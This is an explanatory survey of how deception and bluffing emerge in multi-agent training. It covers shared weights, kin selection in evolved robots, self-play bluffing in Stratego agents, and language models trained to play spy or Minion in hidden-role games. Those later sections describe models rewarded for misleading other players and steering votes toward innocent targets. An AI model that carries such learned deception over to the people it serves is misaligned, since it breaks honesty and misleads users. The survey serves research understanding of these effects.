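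Over a full circle, b averages 1/3 and c averages 2/3, but developers normally keep the network from a single point in training. On a circle of radius 0.3, the bluffing rate ranges from 3% to 63%. A researcher who tested the network at the low end would find almost no bluffing in an agent that had bluffed with most of its Low cards a few updates earlier.

### When agents cannot tell their roles apart

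Sharing weights is most limiting when agents must behave differently but have identical policies and no way to tell themselves apart. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. They earn 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can succeed every time, but agents with identical policies can do no better than each toss a fair coin, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, or 1/2 for two agents and 1/512 for ten.

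Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for two groups of agents with different abilities. They propose masks that block each group's unavailable actions, and conclude that this restores the best possible outcome. The masks separate the groups, but in their example the members of a group must also choose different actions from one another, so the network would still need information about which member it is controlling.

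All of these examples are cooperative, so applying them to deception is an inference. The betting game shows what could happen. Suppose the network can't distinguish a player 1 who holds Low from a player 2 who faces a bet, and puts in the extra chip with the same probability q in both cases. The update on q is

(2 − 3q)/2 + (3q − 1)/2 = 1/2

which is positive whatever q is. Training pushes q up to 1, so player 1 bets every hand and player 2 calls every time. Bets now reveal nothing about the card, and a bluff no longer misleads anyone.

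Leaving the role out of the network's input would weaken deception that depends on a hidden role, such as the impostor's, because the network would have no signal for when to mislead. It wouldn't prevent deception based on other private information, such as a player's hidden card.

### When the roles interfere with each other

A role input lets a network represent different policies, but training on one role can still disrupt the policy for the other. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, using agents that must each reach the landmark of their own colour but cannot see what colour they are. Separate networks learn this easily because each always heads for the same colour. A shared network with no role input tends to send every agent to a position between the landmarks. Even when the shared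 network also received each agent's number, which should solve the problem, performance fell sharply with as few as three colours.

Tessera and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the gradients of different agents. In the Specialisation Game, when a network received both observations and agent numbers, the agents' gradients conflicted, so an update that helped one agent tended to hurt another. When the network received only the agent numbers, the conflict nearly disappeared and the agents earned more reward.

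The betting game can show the same effect. Give the network three weights, u, v and m, and let

b = u + m and c = v + m

so that m affects both roles. At b = 0.1 and c = 0.6, bluffing pays, and the push on b is +0.1. Calling loses money, and the push on c is −0.35. The shared weight m receives the sum, −0.25. The bluffing rate therefore changes in proportion to 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, and the network bluffs *less* although bluffing would earn more. This setback is temporary. The update still stops only where both pushes are zero, so the overlap changes the route without moving the equilibrium.

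Interference could weaken either deception or its detection, depending on which role influences the shared weights more. With one impostor and five honest crew members, the crew would supply about five times as much training experience, so the impostor's play would probably suffer more. With many deceivers and a single inspector, detection would be more likely to suffer. None of the experiments on interference described here tested this. The effect may also partly correct itself in a contest, because worse detection makes deception more rewarding, and updates then reinforce deception more strongly.

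Sharing weights can also help both roles. Christianos and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse with 16 robots and rare rewards. Robots with separate networks earned almost no reward (0.33), while robots sharing one network that was given their agent numbers averaged 21.3, though the shared network's results varied widely between runs.

Developers also have good reasons to remove interference. Christianos and colleagues group similar agents and give each group its own weights. Tessera and colleagues use a second network to generate each agent's weights from its ID number, and their agents were about as varied as agents with separate networks. If interference had been limiting deception, these methods would remove that limit.

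### When the network is too small

A shared network might also lack the capacity to hold two complex policies. Christianos and colleagues tested this by widening the network as they added colours, from 128 units per layer to 401 with eight colours. The larger networks still failed to learn the task, so the researchers attribute the failure to interference instead.

Capacity could matter more in games of deception, although this too is an inference. Limited capacity would probably weaken detection more than deception, because a crew member may have to compare several stories with a long history of what everyone did, while an impostor knows the truth and needs only one convincing story. A network too small to tell similar situations apart would make the same mistake as the observer in the eye-contact example.

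## Do copies in training share interests as clones in evolution do?

Clones in nature often help each other, which biologists explain by their shared genes. The same reasoning applies to agents that share weights only if a change to the weights has to benefit every copy, as a change to a clone's genes does.

### When it pays to help a relative

A gene can spread by helping its carrier reproduce, or by helping relatives that carry the same gene. Inclusive fitness counts both effects, weighting the benefit to each relative by its relatedness, k, which is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, states that a gene for a costly act of help should spread when

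k × benefit > cost

Suppose an animal that has found food can call another over. The crowding lowers the caller's fitness by 1 unit, and the food raises the listener's by 3. Calling a full sibling is worthwhile, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1, but calling a cousin is not, because 1/8 × 3 is only 0.375.

A false call reverses the signs. If it lures the listener away from the food, the caller avoids the crowding and gains 1, while the listener loses 3. Selection then favours deceiving a cousin but not a full sibling or a clone, so high relatedness promotes honest signals.

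*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall and either kept the reward or split it among the other seven robots in their group. The experiment ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit. Sharing became common whenever relatedness exceeded the cost divided by the benefit, as the rule predicts. The robots could not remember past interactions, and their neural networks had only 33 connections, so the effect does not require understanding kinship.

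Relatedness discourages the false call because the listener loses more than the caller gains. In a zero-sum game the two amounts are equal, and partial relatedness makes no difference to how the players should act. Suppose each player in the betting game counts the other's winnings with weight k. Player 1 then tries to maximise

J₁ + kJ₂ = (1 − k)J₁

For siblings this halves every payoff, but player 1 should still bluff with a third of its Low cards. Only clones, with k = 1, have no reason to bluff or to win.

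### Honest signals between brothers

Relatives can also disagree about how much help one of them should get. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this with a game named after Sir Philip Sidney, an English poet who gave his water to another soldier while lying wounded on a battlefield. In *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, a 1997 Web of Stories recording, Maynard Smith says that in his version the soldier is Sidney's brother, so Sidney has a stake in the soldier's survival. The soldier can ask for the water, but Sidney cannot tell whether he is dying or only thirsty.

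In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997) work out when the request can be honest. As a numerical example of their version, suppose that giving up the water lowers Sidney's chance of survival from 1 to 0.8. Drinking it raises the soldier's chance to 1, from 0.1 if he is dying or 0.7 if he is thirsty. The table shows how handing over the water changes each brother's inclusive fitness.

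| Soldier's state | Change for the soldier | Change for Sidney |
|---|---|---|
| Dying | 0.9 − 0.2/2 = +0.8 | 0.9/2 − 0.2 = +0.25 |
| Thirsty | 0.3 − 0.2/2 = +0.2 | 0.3/2 − 0.2 = −0.05 |

The brothers agree that a dying soldier should have the water, but a thirsty soldier wants it more than Sidney wants to give it. If asking carries no penalty, the thirsty soldier will also claim to be dying. The request is reliable only if making it lowers the soldier's payoff by at least 0.2, which cancels his gain from lying.

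If the two were clones, the two columns would be identical (+0.7 and +0.1), so the soldier would have no reason to exaggerate and a free request would be reliable. Maynard Smith points out that free signals can be honest whenever the two sides want the same outcome.

Honest signaling can also leave both sides worse off than no signaling. If dying and thirsty soldiers are equally common, honest requests at a cost of 0.2 give the soldier an average inclusive fitness of 1.2 and Sidney 1.275. If Sidney always gave up the water without a request, the soldier would get 1.4 and Sidney 1.3. Bergstrom and Lachmann find the same problem in a version where both brothers' needs vary continuously. Both do worse with costly signals than without signals whenever relatedness is below about 0.82, a range that includes full siblings.

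### Robots that evolved to mislead each other

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, tested how relatedness affects signalling. Ten robots at a time searched a three-metre square arena containing a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

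Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. A network of 30 connections, encoded in an artificial genome, controlled the robot's movement and light. All genomes started random, so the light had no meaning at first.

The researchers compared colonies of ten clones with colonies of ten unrelated robots under two selection rules. The parents of the next generation were the top-scoring 20% of all robots under individual selection, and all the robots from the top-scoring 20% of colonies under colony selection. For each of the four combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 100 colonies in simulation for 500 generations. The evolved genomes produced the same behaviour in real robots.

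For comparison, the researchers also evolved colonies whose blue lights were disabled.

| Colony | Selection | Signals that evolved | Colony's score compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Light near food (12 populations) or near poison (8) | Higher |
| Clones | Individual | Light near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colony | Light near food or near poison | Higher |
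| Unrelated | Individual | Light far from the food | Lower |

Deceptive signals evolved only among unrelated robots under individual selection. In all 20 of these populations, robots tended to light up when far from the food, yet in 17 of them robots were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues measured attraction by placing robots 50 centimetres from a stationary robot with its light on and checking whether they moved closer.

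Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots evolved to approach blue light because early robots flashed at random but gathered at the food, so there was more blue light there and approaching it helped robots find food. Once robots had evolved this attraction, a robot could mislead others and reduce the competition by flashing away from the food. In a separate experiment, robots that had to flash at random did evolve to approach blue light. In the deceptive populations, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

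Sharing either genes or a score was enough to prevent the deceptive strategy. Unrelated robots signalled usefully when their colony succeeded or failed together, and clones did so even when the researchers ranked them individually. But individual selection seems to have weakened the clones' signals. Among clones that had evolved to mark the poison, those under colony selection lit up 82% of the time they detected it, compared with 18% for those under individual selection.

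### What the later robot experiments found

The group's later work suggests that the unrelated robots were mainly concealing information. In Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, unrelated robots again evolved under individual selection. The information their lights gave about the food peaked at generation 16, then fell sharply as robots evolved to go dark near the food, but it never reached zero. Robots still gathered there, and some still flashed, so following the light remained slightly useful. As other robots responded less to the light, hiding it brought less benefit.

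Like bets in the betting game, the robots' lights could mislead because they were still partly informative: blue light pointed weakly towards the food.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller's *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011) studied groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each level. All evolved under individual selection, and signals were more reliable at higher relatedness. Unrelated robots' lights gave less information about the food than the lights of robots that could not see blue. Selection did not favor hiding the food in the blind populations, so their lights revealed it by accident.

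Living organisms show a similar pattern. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports an evolution experiment with bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals, in which signalling partly broke down at lower relatedness. Mitri and colleagues cite ground squirrels, which are more likely to give alarm calls in groups of relatives.

Agents with different jobs can develop useful signals when they share a score. In Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues' *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), a sender could detect food at one of five sites, and the pair's score was the share of time the receiver spent at the right site. Receivers scored about 0.2 without signals, the same as guessing, and 0.47 with them. The signals grew out of accidental cues, because a sender returned sooner when the food was nearby.

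### Why shared weights are not shared genes

Ten clones under individual selection resemble ten agents that run on one network and earn separate rewards, but the usual self-play update leaves out the harm an agent does to its copy. Selection includes that harm. If a mutation makes clones mislead each other, all ten carry it, and the points that the misled robots lose make their shared genome less likely to survive. Selection responds only roughly to the effect on the whole group, because it depends on how many of the ten reach the top 20%.

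Suppose one network controls two robots, and each finds food once and calls the other over with probability s. On average, a robot gains 3s from the other's calls and loses s by making its own, so its return is 2s. Clones would evolve to always call, because a mutation that raises s benefits both.

Self-play would train the same network not to call. The update counts only how each robot's calls affect its own return, so each role contributes −1 to the gradient on s. Training drives s to 0, and both robots get a return of 0 when each could have got 2. If the program rewarded each robot with the sum of both returns, the total gradient on s would be +4, and training would favour calling, as evolution does for clones.

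Shared weights therefore resemble shared genes only when reward is shared too. In the hide-and-seek example described earlier, hiders share weights and a team reward, so they are like clones to each other. Hiders and seekers also share weights, but their rewards are opposed.

In some simulations, an agent's network weights serve as its genes. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), up to 2,500 agents foraged, reproduced and died in a grid world. Each newborn inherited its parent's weights with small random changes, and no agent learned during its lifetime. Parents evolved to feed their young, and fed them more in worlds where feeding extended an infant's life more. Parent and offspring had nearly the same weights, as self-play copies do, but the weights spread only when agents reproduced.

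### Cooperation between copies

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma show that copies can fail to cooperate. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained policies by self-play in a repeated version. The policies cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation each player's best move, which removed the dilemma. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that share a policy but earn rewards only from their own games with four neighbours. As its title indicates, cooperation can break down when such agents explore by trying actions other than the one they currently rate best.

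*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives a counterexample by proving that copies can learn to cooperate in the repeated game if they remember the previous round. Cooperation is one of several stable outcomes in this setting. Neither copy earns the other's reward, but each can respond to the other's last move, so defecting now may reduce the defector's later reward. This mechanism could also support cooperation between players with different weights.

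In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave 64 learning agents different artificial genotypes, each a string of six genes. They added every opponent's payoff to an agent's reward in proportion to the genes the two shared. Agents then cooperated with the opponents that Hamilton's rule predicted. Without the added reward, all the agents defected, even though each agent's opponents included itself.

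In this design, an agent's genotype is a label that affects its reward and is unrelated to its network. For future work, Rosseau and colleagues propose running all the agents on one set of weights, with the genotype as a role input. Two agents could then have identical weights and a relatedness of zero. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise defines relatedness by agents' tasks and goals.

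### How primates differ from both

Primates in a group are often related, but they are not clones. In many monkey species, females stay in the group they were born into, so a female may live among her mother, sisters and cousins. Half-sisters have a relatedness of 1/4. In the food example, a false call would benefit the caller overall if it deceived a half-sister, whose loss counts as 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 to the caller, but not if it deceived a full sister. Kinship therefore reduces the incentive to deceive without removing it, and the incentive varies from pair to pair.

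An animal can favour its relatives by recognising them or by living near them. Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested both in their grid world. When they removed the signal that told agents which infants were their own, the link between the benefit of feeding and how much agents fed their young weakened. It weakened further when newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. In self-play, every opponent is a copy, but copies have no reason to favour each other if the reward gives them no stake in each other's success.

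Primates also recognise individuals and remember how they behaved, which allows unrelated animals to cooperate. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots without memory evolved to help clones but actively avoided helping unrelated partners. Without memory, the robots could not return favours or punish cheats.

Developers can give trained agents some of these abilities. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) gave every player a visible identity colour and a network with memory, so players could track what others had done earlier in the game. But agents normally start each game with an empty memory. A seeker's weights can reflect how often hiders use decoys in general, but the seeker cannot remember that a particular hider fooled it in the last game.

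| Feature of primate life | Closest equivalent in training | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Similar brains and instincts | Several agents run on the same parameters | Weights |
| A stake in relatives' success | An agent's reward includes part of another's | Reward |
| Recognising individuals | Observations include a lasting identity | Memory, which needs an identity to attach events to |
| Remembering past treatment | Memory carries over from game to game | Memory |
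| Living with the same animals for years | The same agents meet in many linked games | Repeated contact |

These differences could make deception less harmful to the deceiver in self-play than among baboons. A baboon that tricks a companion may lose that companion's trust. When a hider tricks a seeker, training may make seekers harder to fool, but this hurts all hiders in later games. The return from the original game doesn't include that harm, so it doesn't count against the trick.

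## Do agents trained against their own copies learn to bluff?

Agents trained against their own copies learn to bluff when the game rewards it. Because the same network plays both sides, losing to a bluff also trains it to spot that bluff. Training should therefore eliminate tricks that an alert opponent can see through and leave bluffs that work even on an opponent who expects them.

### How bluffing and detection train each other

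In the betting game, a bluff looks exactly like an honest bet. To see what happens to a cruder trick, suppose player 1 can bet quickly or slowly without affecting the payoffs, and the untrained network happens to bet quickly with High and slowly with Low.

Slow bets now reveal that player 1 is bluffing. Player 2 wins 2 by calling a slow bet and loses 1 by folding, so it learns to call them all. A slow bluff then loses 2, while checking would lose only 1, so player 1 stops making slow bluffs. Player 1 has so far made quick bets only with High, so player 2 has learned to fold to them. A quick bluff therefore wins 1, and player 1 soon learns to make some.

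At equilibrium, bluffs make up a quarter of the bets at each speed player 1 uses, as they do when all bets look the same. Player 2 can no longer learn anything from the speed of a bet, but player 1 still bluffs with a third of its Low cards.

This happens only if both roles keep learning. If the program froze player 2 at the stage when it folded to every quick bet, player 1 would learn to bet quickly with every card and win 1 on every hand. The copy also practices only against tricks that the network tries.

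Even when both roles learn, they may keep adjusting to each other without settling. Under plain self-play, the bluffing and calling rates in the betting game circle the equilibrium, so agents for larger games need some way to damp the cycle.

### How to damp the cycle

DeepNash, an agent that the AI company DeepMind built for the board game Stratego, uses a method called regularized Nash dynamics. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it works by changing the rewards. The program keeps a reference policy and penalises the agent for actions that its own policy makes more probable than the reference does:

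modified reward = r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′) / π′_ref(a′))

Here a and π are the player's own action and policy, a′ and π′ are the opponent's, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Each player receives the other's penalty as a bonus, so the game stays zero-sum.

In each round of training, the policies in the modified game settle at a single point instead of circling. The program then uses the settled policy as the reference for the next round. In simple games, the settled policies provably approach an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash applies the same steps to a deep neural network.

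A simplified version, which replaces the logarithms with a straight pull towards the reference, shows the effect in the betting game. Let the program change the two rates in proportion to

Bluffing: (2 − 3c)/2 − (b − b_ref)/2

Calling: (3b − 1)/2 − (c − c_ref)/2

The first term in each line is the ordinary self-play push, and the second is the pull. If both reference rates start at 1/2, the rounds go as follows.

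| Round | Reference rates (bluff, call) | Rates settle at (bluff, call) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.400, 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.400, 0.700 | 0.330, 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.330, 0.690 | 0.326, 0.668 |
| Equilibrium | | 0.333, 0.667 |

Each round cuts the remaining distance to the equilibrium by about 68%. The network ends up bluffing at a steady rate, with about a third of its Low cards, whereas under plain self-play the rate would rise and fall.

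### DeepNash's bluffs

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. Players see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces fight, both players see what they are, and the higher-numbered piece usually captures the lower. The main exception is the weak Spy, which can capture the strongest piece, the 10, by attacking it.

DeepNash learned how to arrange its pieces and how to move them by playing itself, without any human games. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the games site Gravon, which put it third in the site's rankings.

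Perolat and colleagues describe several bluffs from games on the site. In a positive bluff, a player moves a weak piece as if it were a stronger one. DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, which is a 2, as a player might with a 10. The opponent apparently took it for the 10 and led it towards the Spy, which attacked the Scout and lost. This fits Sobel's definition of a bluff, because DeepNash would have had little reason to chase the 8 with a Scout that the opponent could recognise and capture with the 8.

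In another game, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might do with a Spy. The threat allowed DeepNash to capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later, before the 5 could take the Scout and reveal that it wasn't a Spy.

In a negative bluff, a strong piece passes for a weaker one. DeepNash moved an unrevealed 10, and the opponent, apparently thinking it was a weak piece posing as a strong one, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In terms of the betting game, this looks more like an honest bet with a High card that player 2 calls than like a bluff. If weak pieces never posed as strong ones, players would have little reason to call by attacking an unknown piece that behaves like a 10.

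DeepNash also gives up material to keep its pieces hidden. In one position, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but did not consider the move, probably because the fight would have revealed the 9. In another, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but its network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Many of the opponent's strongest pieces had been revealed, while none of DeepNash's had been in a fight.

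These are selected positions, so they don't show how often DeepNash bluffs or how much it gains by doing so. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" because a human observer might naturally describe the moves that way. Moves that fit this description come close to meeting the definition of deception in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which is systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. The definition does not require that a system literally have beliefs or goals. The paper's examples include the poker program Pluribus, which bluffed people into folding, and the feints of AlphaStar, an agent for the video game *StarCraft II*. A policy that regularly makes weak pieces look strong would meet this standard, but one lucky chase would not.

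### Ataraxos against the most decorated human player

DeepNash's record on Gravon now looks less impressive. According to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, most players had left the site by 2022, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9. Those who beat it included Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time.

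Their own agent, Ataraxos, beat Niemeijer over three weeks with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Ataraxos also learned by playing itself, with the current versions of its two networks playing both sides. One network arranges the pieces and the other moves them. Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

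Like DeepNash, Ataraxos damps the cycle by pulling its policy towards a reference. For moves, the reference is always random play, but the pull weakens and the policy updates get smaller as training goes on.

The betting game shows why the pull and the steps should shrink together. With the reference rates fixed at 1/2, the pull used in the table makes the rates settle at 0.4 for bluffing and 0.7 for calling. A pull one-fifth as strong moves the settling point much closer to the equilibrium, to about 0.345 and 0.677, but damps the cycle less. If the program multiplies every change by 0.1, the distance from the settling point shrinks by about 4% per step under the strong pull but grows slightly under the weak one. The rates settle under the weak pull only if the multiplier is below about 0.09.

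Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too quickly brought rapid gains at first but made the policy predictable and often easy to exploit. In the betting game, a player whose every choice is predictable cannot profit from bluffs.

The evidence that Ataraxos bluffs comes from the people who played it. They observed that it uses certain bluffs less often than human players do, but also makes bluffs that people consider far too risky. They found its pieces hard to identify from their movements and its starting arrangements less predictable than those of humans. Training against a prepared opponent should produce this kind of play, but the players reported impressions rather than counts. They also felt that Ataraxos was unnaturally lucky and always had the right piece in the right place, so some of the apparent deception may have been chance or good positional play.

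Sokota and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the time, Ataraxos encloses its Flag in Bombs, which protect it from most attackers. Even an opponent who knows the exact rate can't assume that the Flag is behind Bombs.

Niemeijer's games of Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side that calls for more bluffing, tested how well this style holds up against someone who has had time to study it. In 50 games against a version that did not use search to simulate possible continuations before each move, he won 21, lost 26 and drew 3. He then played 50 games against the full version, which used the same arrangements and had a similar style. He won 14, lost 31 and drew 5. He did worse despite his experience, although search also made the second opponent stronger.

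An agent can win a game with hidden information without deceiving its opponent. In the betting game, a player 1 who never bluffs averages 1/2 against an opponent who calls every bet, which is more than an equilibrium player, who sometimes bluffs, would earn against the same opponent. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players see only their own territory and the cells next to it. The current network played both sides during training. The agent then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Straka and colleagues list feints among the game's tactics, but a player can also win through better timing or faster growth, so these scores don't show whether the agent feints.

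### Language models that play the spy

Researchers also train language models in hidden-role games, where private instructions replace private cards and a model can mislead the other players through what it writes.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, based a training method called SpyRL on the party game Who Is the Spy? Five players each write a summary, a story or a maths problem with its solution, all from the same source text. Four players, the civilians, see the whole text, while the spy's version has a gap covering 20% of it for summaries and stories and 40% for maths. The players then compare what everyone wrote and vote on who the spy is.

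A single policy, the performer, writes for both the spy and the civilians, so the spy competes with current copies of itself. A second policy, the detector, casts the votes. Wang and colleagues update the two policies separately but do not make clear whether the policies share underlying weights.

The detector earns 1 for a correct vote. The spy loses reward for each vote it gets above the civilians' average, and the civilians as a group gain what the spy loses. Suppose the spy gets three votes and two civilians get one each, so the civilians average half a vote. With both of the method's scaling factors set to 1, the spy's reward is

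−(3 − 0.5) = −2.5

The two civilians who got a vote earn 0.125 each, and the other two earn 1.125 each.

The program then compares each reward with the usual reward for that role, using the same correction as *SPIRAL*. If spies usually get −3, a spy that gets −2.5 has done better than usual, so training reinforces what it wrote even though most players caught it. The network can therefore learn to hide the gap a little better long before it learns to hide it completely.

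SpyRL also makes the contest between bluffing and detection explicit by training the two roles in turn. Roughly, it switches to the performer once the detector finds the spy 90% of the time, and back to the detector once the error rate reaches 40%. Wang and colleagues intend each switch to the performer to encourage better and more deceptive writing.

To test these choices, they measured how well a small model solved maths problems from Math500 after different kinds of training.

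| Training | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Performer only, with a frozen detector | 72.3% |
| Detector only, with a frozen performer | 69.2% |
| Both at the same time | 53.1% |
| Alternating, without the correction for roles | 61.9% |
| Alternating, with the correction | 79.5% |

With a frozen detector, most of the gain came in the first 40 of 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues argue that the detector could no longer distinguish good answers from slightly better ones, so its votes stopped being useful. This supports the idea that each side needs the other to keep improving. But training both at once made the model worse than no training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable early votes that damaged the performer, whose poor writing then gave the detector little to learn from.

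These scores measure maths ability, not deception. When Wang and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4o, to rank the summaries and stories, the players who had received more votes tended to have written worse ones. A spy can therefore avoid suspicion by writing well enough to hide the gap in what it saw. This may mislead the voters about what the spy saw without saying anything false about the source. The spy might also invent details to fill the gap, but the scores don't show which strategy it used.

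### When the opponents do not learn

In the first experiments in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained controlled one player. Fixed pretrained models, rather than current or earlier copies of that model, controlled the others. The trained player took different roles in six games and received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

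Win-loss reward did not reliably teach the model to play. In Werewolf, its average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The model did best overall in Secret Hitler, averaging about 0.61 across training.

When Zhang and colleagues trained individual Avalon roles separately, only the Assassin improved steadily. The Assassin is on the evil side and can still win after that side has lost its missions if it identifies Merlin, a good player, so its reward depends largely on detection. The trained Assassin often gave short, agreeable replies during the game and saved its real decision for the end. The Minion, another evil role, depends more on concealment and persuasion, and its results stayed much noisier.

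A win or loss gives less information about each lie in these games than in the betting game. When player 2 calls half of all bets, a bluff loses 0.5 on average and a check always loses 1. After about 36 bluffs, the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. One lie in a long discussion among several players may matter much less. If it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, reaching the same threshold takes about 2,500 games with that lie.

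Zhang and colleagues got clearer results by rewarding deception more directly. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the other players vote for someone else. The researchers let the Minion choose an innocent target and rewarded it when the others voted for that target and not for the Werewolf. The table compares the first 20 training steps with the last 20.

| Model | Increase in votes for the Minion's target | Increase in votes that spared the Werewolf | Increase in wins for the Werewolf's side |
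|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7% | 36.5% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 12.2% | 16.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |

This is more direct evidence of learned deception than a win rate, because the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and still steers votes towards someone else. Zhang and colleagues caution that the votes may have moved for several reasons, including evidence, repetition, confidence or quirks of the models being persuaded. Those models also never learned from their mistakes, so a crude trick could keep working throughout training.

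In later experiments, one model controlled every player on a side, so teammates shared weights. The opponents stayed fixed. Training rewarded the model for identifying hidden roles and influencing votes, and penalized it for revealing secret information. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. A model trained to play the good side in nine-player Werewolf won 72% to 96% of its games against nine different models playing the wolves. This suggests that detection can carry over to unfamiliar opponents, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on a model trained to play the wolves. They also note that training both sides at once could produce escalation or cycles that their experiments do not capture.

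### Why these bluffs work on people

Training against a fixed opponent selects for whatever fools that opponent most. If player 2 always folds, for example, the agent learns to bluff every time and wins 1 per hand. Self-play selects for an equilibrium policy, which a well-prepared copy cannot exploit but which would win only 1/3 per hand against the same player 2.

In return, it wins that amount from everyone, however often they call. People who rarely call lose to the bluffs, and people who often call lose more to the High cards. Player 1 doesn't need to know how often an opponent calls, so it can do this against someone it never faced in training.

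This guarantee applies to equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, and DeepNash and Ataraxos only approximate such equilibria. It does not extend to games like Werewolf, where several players have to work out who is on their side. The Stratego results still fit the guarantee well. DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs without having trained against any of them.

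A bluff learned against copies can also work against people, because both draw similar conclusions from the same move. Chasing an 8 is usually safe only with a stronger piece, so an unknown piece that does this is probably strong. Players can infer this from the rules of the game, without a code that only the copies know. An opponent who suspects a bluff still can't see what the piece is.

Tricks that depend on a copy's quirks are less likely to work on other opponents. When Ataraxos uses search, it simulates games in which its own network also plays the opponent. Sokota and colleagues normally penalise search for moving too far from the network's policy. With this penalty, search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. Search without the penalty lowered the rating to 1733, because it exploited quirks of the network that other opponents did not share.

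## Does a critic that sees everything remove the hidden information?

A centralized critic can receive the information a deceiver is hiding, such as a bluffer's card. The actor never receives that information, so it must use the same action probabilities in every situation that looks the same to it. Training with the critic can only move the actor toward the response that works best on average across those situations, and in theory a critic restricted to the actor's own observations would do the same.

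### One training step in the betting game

Suppose both players are at the equilibrium of the betting game. Player 2's critic receives player 1's card and the bet, while player 2's actor receives only the bet. In this hand, player 1 holds Low and bluffs. The actor, which calls with probability 2/3, calls and wins 2.

The training program then scores the call. With a Low card, the critic values a call at +2 and a fold at −1. To a player who calls two-thirds of the time, the situation is therefore worth

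(2/3)(2) + (1/3)(−1) = +1

The call did better than this by 1, so the program adjusts the actor's weights to make calling a bet more probable.

But the program can't make calling more probable only after a bluff, because the actor's input is the same after a bluff as after an honest bet. The bettor holds a High card in three-quarters of bets. In those hands the critic values a call at −2, so the update pushes the same calling rate back down.

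| Card behind the bet | Share of bets | Critic's value for a call | Critic's value for a fold |
|---|---|---|---|
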